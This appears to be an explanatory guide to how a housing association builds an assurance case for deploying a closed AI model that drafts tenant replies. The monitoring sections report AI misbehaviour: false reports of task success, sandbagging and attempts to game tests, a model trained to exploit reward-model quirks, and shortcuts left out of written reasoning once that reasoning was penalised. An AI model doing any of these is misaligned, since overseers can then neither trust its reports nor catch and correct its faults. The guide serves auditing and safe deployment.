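Here a deployer has one advantage over the specialists, because its live traffic is not a test. Suppose the association finds false reports of success in 2 of 400 test tasks and in 14 of 400 live tasks that staff sampled at random. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (z ≈ 3). Evaluation awareness could explain it, but so could harder live tasks. Replaying the live tasks as tests would help distinguish the two. If the false reports persist, the live tasks were probably harder, but if they vanish, the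 association should trust its tests less and its sampling of live work more.

### Underperforming on purpose

Researchers use the term "sandbagging" for a model deliberately performing worse than it can. In a test of dangerous capabilities, sandbagging would make the model look safer than it is. A deployer comparing models might also mistake it for a lack of ability.

Current models try to work out what a test is for, but they do not always succeed. Forkast describes a sandbagging test by the evaluation company Apollo that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game. In about 70% of the samples where it tried, the model was completely wrong about which behaviour Apollo was measuring, so its strategy did not serve its purpose. This is mildly reassuring about GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is not a safeguard, because a later model may guess better.

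Outsiders have trouble detecting a model that underperforms skilfully. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an AI Security Institute exercise in which one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. Black-box tests failed because a sandbagging model could convincingly imitate a weaker one. Training the models briefly on a correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so some were wrongly flagged as sandbagging.

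Sandbagging on a test of hacking ability makes little practical difference for the repairs assistant, since the association never measures that ability. It matters more to the Institute, whose results the association and everyone else rely on.

### What more access buys

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors can't audit a model thoroughly if they see only its inputs and outputs. An auditor with the weights can search systematically for inputs that cause failures, while a black-box auditor has to guess them and can't reliably tell why a failure occurred. They also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. To address developers' worries about leaks, they proposed combining secure premises, controlled software connections and legal duties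 of confidentiality.

Researchers have since tested this by planting an objective in a model and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known quirks in the software that scores answers during training. One supposed quirk was that the software gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams who did not know about this training had three days to investigate the model. Anthropic followed with *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), in which an AI system investigated the same model using chat, data search and tools for examining the model's internals.

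| Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Weights and training data | All three found the hidden objective |
| One human team | API only | Did not find it |
| AI investigator, one attempt | Chat, training data and internal tools | Found it 13% of the time |
| AI investigator, many attempts combined | The same | Found it 42% of the time |

The human result supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team failed, and it lacked the training data as well as the weights. Searching the data was a powerful way to find the objective, so the game doesn't show that the other teams succeeded because they could look inside the model. The AI investigator's results show that even an auditor with full access can fail most of the time.

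In the benchmark *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds for AI investigators to examine. On average, the investigators did best with tools that generated many varied prompts without looking inside the model. Some tools that did look inside produced useful evidence that the investigators failed to use. The investigators' success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

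All of these experiments had a known answer, but an auditor who finds nothing in a commercial model can't check whether they missed a problem. A deployer therefore has good reason to ask what the auditor could see, and better reason to ask whether the auditor has ever found a planted problem in a comparable model.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this sometimes reveals why they act as they do. For example, a model may write that it will skip a step because the checker won't notice, and a monitor that reads this can stop the model.

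However, the written reasoning may not contain everything that influences the answer, and training can make it less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention, which a monitor relying on the reasoning would miss, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

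Written reasoning that reveals misbehaviour is therefore strong evidence of it, but reasoning that reveals none is only weak evidence that the model behaved well. Customers of closed models have even less evidence, because vendors often withhold the reasoning or supply only a summary. The association also can't tell whether a vendor's training discouraged a model from mentioning shortcuts. It can use the wording in Google's account to ask the vendor whether any penalty or reward during training applied to the model's written reasoning.

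### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, notes that this was up from "very low" in the previous report. Anthropic divides misalignment into three categories: known problems, unknown problems that affect a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown problems that appear only in certain contexts. It considers severe unknown misalignment that affects behaviour everywhere very unlikely, but for unknown misalignment that depends on context, it claims only that the expected harm is low.

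In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July, but they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who read only the public version would have had too favourable a view of that monitoring.

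The review was light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

Reviewers with more access may be persuaded by evidence that readers can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on a different subject, drew on much deeper access. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers.

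Even a developer with complete access to its records can miss cases. When Anthropic looked for cases of its models breaking into real systems, it first scanned about 141,000 records and found three. Only while preparing material for METR did it notice that it had missed a set of records that also involved internet access, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

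A deployer can't repeat METR's work, but it can copy some of its reporting practices. Both METR documents state near the top what the reviewers saw and what the developer was allowed to remove. The association could do the same for its own tests, and should look for such a statement in any outside assessment that a vendor sends. It should also note the date the assessment applies to, because a finding that rests on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. METR's opinion concerned July, before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2.

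The most useful habit to borrow is asking why a model would not cause serious harm: because it can't, because it won't, or because someone would catch it in time.

| Reason for confidence | What the association has |
|---|---|
| It can't | Its own limits on tools and spending, which it can check line by line |
| It won't | Its tests of ordinary work, and the vendor's word about rare or recognised conditions |
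| Someone would catch it | The share of planted errors that staff find, and comparisons with the diary and job sheets |

For a developer, the first reason weakens as models improve. The association is better placed because its spending limits hold however clever the model is. Those limits can't stop bad advice, though, and the association has only its tests, its written emergency notice and its staff to guard against that.

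## Writing the assurance case and deciding whether to deploy

By this stage the association has a system card, a contract, several sets of test results and a list of limits on what its assistant can access. To decide whether to switch the assistant on, the association still needs an assurance case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptable for a given use.

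Engineers call an assurance case a safety case when the concern is harm to people. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil, rail and high-rise housing industries followed after disasters of their own. The regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that it has met that goal. This approach suits products that change too fast for detailed rules.

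### Claims, evidence, assumptions and doubts

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the assistant can read only one tenant's record at a time". Evidence is a record that helps show whether the claim is true, such as a test log. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

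People often leave out the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI safety case in which the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack rested directly on evidence. The association would make the same mistake if it concluded that tenants receive few bad replies just because staff catch 80% of planted errors. It also needs to know how many drafts are bad, and it has to assume that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones. The case should state that assumption, because it may be false.

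A defeater is a doubt that could undo a claim. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes a method of building confidence by eliminating defeaters one at a time. For example, one defeater is that real errors are harder to spot than planted ones. The association can remove much of this doubt by re-reading replies that staff have approved. Some doubts will remain, as is expected even in well-supported cases (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 2025), and the person who signs needs to see them.

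For a closed model, each claim also needs a label that shows where its support comes from:

- *Tested*: the deployer checked the claim on its own application and holds the results.
- *Documents*: the claim rests on what the vendor, an auditor or another outside body wrote.
- *Assumed*: the deployer has no evidence that bears directly on the claim.

The main claim usually needs all its supporting claims to be true, so testing five of them doesn't make up for assuming a sixth. Pieces of evidence can also share a weakness, which is why *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering common causes of failure. For example, if staff mark every test against an out-of-date policy page, all the results will be wrong in the same way.

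A well-organised case can still be worthless. The review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan showed how safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge critics who find no robust evidence that regulating by safety case works. The association can protect itself a little by giving the draft to someone outside the project whose only job is to add defeaters.

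### Bought-in software that the buyer could not examine

Safety engineers faced a version of this problem 25 years ago, when makers of industrial equipment began to rely on operating systems and other software written by others. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive published two reports it had commissioned from the consultancy Adelard on software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP).

Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome's *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)* summarises the approach, in which the buyer compiles an "evidence profile" of the component from tests, technical analysis, its record in earlier use and any certificates. The buyer then works out how the component could fail dangerously and designs the rest of the system to limit the effect.

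Their worked example is DUST-EXPERT, a program that advised on safety measures for explosive dusts in industry. Its developers had to show that it would give a dangerous result in fewer than one in 100 consultations. It relied on Microsoft Windows and several bought-in programming tools. For each one, the case listed the dangerous failures and the defences against them. For example, if a tool turned correct instructions into faulty code, separate analysis and statistical tests of the finished program should reveal it. The program also showed users their entries again so they could spot corrupted data.

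The record in earlier use counted for a lot, because users report faults and developers fix them. Bishop and colleagues give a worst-case formula for the average time between failures:

MTTF ≥ (e × t) ÷ (N × d)

Here e is about 2.718, t is the total time all users have run the software, N is the number of faults at release, and d is the number of failures a fault causes before someone fixes it. Suppose a program is released with ten faults, 1,000 customers each run it for a year, and the developer fixes each fault after one failure. The average time between failures is then at least 2.718 × 1,000 ÷ 10, or about 272 years. If an upgrade adds five new faults, the customers will have run the upgraded version for only 83 years in total after a month, and the guaranteed average drops to at most 45 years. A product that keeps gaining functions may therefore never become more reliable.

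Unlike most of this software, a closed model is general-purpose, its vendor can change it remotely, and it may behave differently when it detects a test.

| Method for SOUP | Does it work for a closed model? |
|---|---|
| Isolating the component, and adding outside checks and interlocks | Yes. Limits on records, tools and spending hold whatever the model writes |
| A "wrapper" that blocks functions nobody needs | Partly. It can block tools, but not topics or skills |
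| Checking each result for plausibility | Partly. Code can check a date or phone number, but not whether advice is sound |
| Statistical testing | Yes for common errors in the stated use, until something changes. No for behaviour that tests don't trigger |
| Record in earlier use | Mostly no. Other customers use the model for other tasks, and the version may be only weeks old |
| Analysis of the code | No. The deployer has neither the code nor the weights |

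A wrapper works well around a graphics library because it can block each function by name. But a language model takes every request through the same text input, so blocking access to its medical knowledge, for example, requires recognising every way of asking for it.

The SOUP precedent also involved more inspection than its name suggests, since at the higher safety levels the buyer might have to analyse the source code. *Integrity Static Analysis of COTS/SOUP* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2003) describes such an analysis of commercial software for a safety-related system. Anyone who cites SOUP to justify using a closed model should therefore add that buyers could sometimes inspect the code. Suppliers could refuse, though. A 2019 paper listed in Adelard's *Research papers* deals with industrial controllers whose makers won't share information with nuclear operators, who still have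 to produce a safety case.

### Separate arguments for the product and the model

Safety researchers at the University of York have adapted safety cases to general-purpose AI. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for safety in a particular context of use and "upstream" for hazards that don't depend on the context, such as a model's ability to explain how to make bombs. The researchers' BIG argument puts upstream and downstream safety in separate modules of a single safety case, beneath an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. It treats a dangerous capability like a common-cause failure, a problem that arises in every product that shares the component.

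*What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) extends the BIG argument to people who build closed models into safety-critical systems, such as clinical chatbots. A report on the website of ONR, the nuclear regulator, likewise recommends considering the whole system before analysing the hazards of the AI component. A deployer would therefore write a long argument about the application, supported mostly by tests, and a short one about the model, supported mostly by documents and assumptions. Keeping the two separate prevents good test results for the application from making the argument about the model look stronger than it is.

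The York researchers also object to any case that amounts to "we tested it and found nothing wrong". Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, not because they don't crash in tests. A deployer that had no part in designing the model can make that argument only about its own application, and only if it starts the case early enough to influence the application's design. If an association writes the case after the software is finished and then discovers that the assistant can open every tenant's record, the problem will be expensive to fix.

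### A case for an assistant that only drafts

Suppose the association begins with an assistant that drafts replies to tenants' emails. It writes from the association's policy pages, reads one tenant's record at a time and can't send anything. The example is invented, including the model, the dates and all the figures. Its top claim reads:

> Twelve trained tenancy officers can use drafting assistant 1.3 from 11 January to 30 June 2027 to draft replies in English to emails about repairs, rent and tenancy rules. The assistant runs on the 3 September 2026 version of model X-4, through the vendor's own API. An officer reads, corrects and sends every reply. When the assistant is used this way, no more than 2% of replies will contain a serious error, and the assistant cannot open another tenant's record or change any record.

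A serious error is one that could cost a tenant money, a legal right or their safety. The association chose 2% because 12 of 600 replies that officers had written without help contained a serious error. Six claims support the top claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Label | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At most 2% of approved replies contain a serious error | Serious errors in 20 of 500 test drafts; officers caught 80 of 100 planted errors; 3 of 400 approved replies in the pilot had one | Tested | Officers may read less carefully after the pilot |
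| 2. The assistant can read only the open record, and can't send or change anything | A programmer read every line of the access code, which refused 200 forbidden requests | Tested | A later update may add a tool |
| 3. Emergencies don't wait for a draft | Officers see the email before the draft; waiting times didn't rise in the pilot | Tested | Winter brings more email |
| 4. The vendor serves the pinned version and gives 30 days' notice of changes | A schedule to the contract | Documents | The weekly tests could miss a small change |
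| 5. The vendor deletes tenants' text within 30 days and doesn't train on it | Data terms and a security audit report | Documents | Practice may differ from the terms |
| 6. No hidden behaviour in the model will get harmful drafts past officers | The system card, which covers other uses | Assumed | The model may have recognised the tests |

The argument for claim 1 multiplies the draft error rate by the officers' miss rate. If 4% of drafts contain a serious error and officers miss 20% of those, 0.8% of approved replies will contain one. The draft error rate could be as high as 5.7% and the miss rate as high as 28%, which together give 1.6%, still under the limit.

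The pilot is a separate check because it measured real errors instead of planted ones. A second officer re-read 400 approved replies before they went out and found three serious errors, or 0.75%. The 95% upper limit is about 1.9%, so the claim passes narrowly. Chance could explain the difference between 0.75% and the earlier 2%, so the pilot doesn't show that the assistant has improved replies.

The association has no direct support for claim 6 and can't get any. It can accept this gap only because of the other claims. The model can't send messages or change records, so the worst it can produce is a convincing but wrong draft, which an officer has a fair chance of catching.

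### Accepting the risk and signing

The association sends 200 replies a day, or 1,000 a week. The residual risks, which remain after all the checks, are:

- about eight replies a week with a serious error;
- more than that if officers stop reading carefully;
- misuse or loss of tenants' text at the vendor;
- hidden behaviour that produces wrong drafts officers find persuasive.

UK safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the organisation keeps reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Having a second person read all 200 replies would be close to a full-time job. The association instead adds a second reader for only the 20 or so replies about eviction or arrears, which would take about 40 minutes a day and cover the errors that could lead to someone losing their home.

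In safety engineering, a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Here the risk owner is the director of housing, who can pay for more checks or stop the service. The head of tenancy signs for the evidence on claims 1 and 3, and the head of IT signs for claims 2 and 4. The data protection officer gives written advice on claim 5. The project manager shouldn't decide whether to accept the risk, because they have the most to lose from a decision not to deploy.

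The director decides to deploy within the terms of the top claim, with the second reader in place. Each month a senior officer will re-read 200 sent replies, and the association will stop using the assistant if six or more contain a serious error. If the true rate is still 0.8%, a monthly sample will reach that threshold by chance less than once in 100 months. If officers have stopped catching errors and the rate has risen to 4%, a sample will reach it in about four months out of five.

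### The same assistant, allowed to act

Now suppose a manager proposes letting the assistant send replies and update tenants' records by itself. The model, policy pages and test results are the same.

| Claim | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| 1. Few serious errors | Fails. Nobody reads the drafts, so the rate is 4%, or about eight bad replies a day |
| 2. No power to send or change | Fails by design. Each new power needs its own limit and its own claim |
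| 3. Emergencies don't wait | Fails. No officer sees the email first, so everything depends on the model noticing |
| 4. Version and notice | Rests on the same contract, but 1,000 replies could go out before the weekly tests reveal a change |
| 5. Tenants' data | Stands, if the vendor receives no new kinds of data |
| 6. No hidden behaviour | Still assumed, but no longer acceptable, since nobody would catch the result |

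Errors also last when the assistant changes records. If it wrongly notes that a tenant has agreed to a repayment plan, officers will later treat the note as fact, and the assistant will use it to draft the next letter.

Claim 1 could hold with a better model. If the model made no more than four serious errors in 500 fresh test drafts, the upper limit on its serious error rate would be about 1.8%. Claims 2 and 3 would still fail because of the design, and no test score would supply the missing evidence for claim 6. The director refuses the proposal. The association could still let the assistant choose between acknowledgements written by staff and send them automatically, since the worst it could do is send the wrong one. An officer would continue to read every email.

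### Wording that matches the evidence

Most readers of an assurance case see only its summary, and people tend to drop conditions when they shorten the case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* is about robots, but its list of what a top claim should identify also suits office software: the system and model versions, tasks, tools, operating conditions, who has authority over what, and the criteria for acceptable risk. A sentence about test results should also give the date and conditions of the tests.

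| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| "The model is safe" | "In November 2026 we tested drafting assistant 1.3, running on model X-4 (3 September version), on 500 past emails. Before review, 4% of drafts had a serious error" |
| "Protected against prompt injection" | "Two of our staff hid instructions in 80 test emails, and no draft followed them. For attacks like these, the upper limit on success is about 3.7%" |
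| "Your data never trains AI" | "The vendor's terms of 1 October 2026 rule out training on our data. We have not verified this" |
| "Independently assured" | "An outside firm reviewed our test method for five days. It did not examine the model" |

If the association has tested only the application, it should never write that the model is safe. Another department might rely on that claim to connect the same model to the payment system, even though the tests covered only letters.

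### What reopens the case

Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume the approved system won't change. A case for a closed model can't assume this, so it needs a list of events that would reopen it. If each event is linked to particular claims, the association doesn't have to redo the whole case when one occurs.

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model version, or notice that the current one will retire | Claims 1, 4 and 6 |
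| New tool, source of data, language or group of users | The top claim, and claims 1 and 2 |
| Changed instructions, filters or policy pages | Claim 1 |
| An incident or near miss | The claim it contradicts, and any that share an assumption with it |
| A new outside finding, such as a published jailbreak or a critical audit | Claims 5 and 6, and any test it casts doubt on |
| Six serious errors in a monthly sample | Claim 1, with the assistant switched off meanwhile |
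| 30 June 2027 | Everything |

Suppose an officer sees a draft that mentions another tenant's arrears. That appears to contradict claim 2, so the association suspends the assistant and checks the log. If the access code opened the wrong record, the claim was false, and the association has to repair the code and test it again. If a colleague had pasted a note about the arrears into the wrong tenant's record years ago, claim 2 is still true, but the association has learned that its records contain other people's data.

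The SOUP paper recommends trying new versions in less critical applications first. The association could use a new model for internal summaries for a month before using it to draft letters to tenants.

### When a gap will not close

Narrowing the use is usually the easiest way to address a gap. If the Polish test results are poor, the association can keep the assistant to English and have Polish-speaking staff answer the other emails. Extra checks help when a person or code can recognise the error, as with the second reader for eviction letters. Another vendor may offer a longer notice period or fuller documents, which would strengthen claims 4 and 5. Claim 6 would probably remain an assumption, because no vendor can prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

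The association might also consider an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that the choice between API and open-source access determines how much control each party has. With its own copy, the association knows which version is running, and nobody can change or withdraw it remotely. If it also runs the model on its own servers, tenants' text doesn't have to go to a vendor. The association could then test claims 4 and 5.

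Inspecting the weights adds much less assurance than people expect. Access to them would allow a white-box audit, but in the auditing experiments even investigators with internal access often missed planted behaviour. Published weights also don't show what data the model was trained on. If the association paid for a specialist's audit, it could gain some evidence for Claim 6, but the claim would still rest partly on assumption.

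The association would also take on work that a vendor does now, including securing the servers, filtering requests and watching for abuse, and its case would need new claims about each of these. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary of the International AI Safety Report. The association's choice hardly affects that, since the weights are already public. A small landlord with no one to run the servers may find a closed model with a good contract easier to assure.

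Sometimes evidence is missing only because nobody has gathered it yet. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, written to decide whether to fund more work. The trial case argues that RobotCorp could make a case for deployment once it has built certain controls and produced the evidence, not that the agent is safe to deploy now. On the basis of a similar argument, the association's director could approve a budget for testing automatic acknowledgements without approving their use.

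If none of these options closes the gap, the association shouldn't deploy the assistant. That decision is easier to accept if the director set the 2% limit before seeing the results and the officers can still answer tenants' emails without the assistant.
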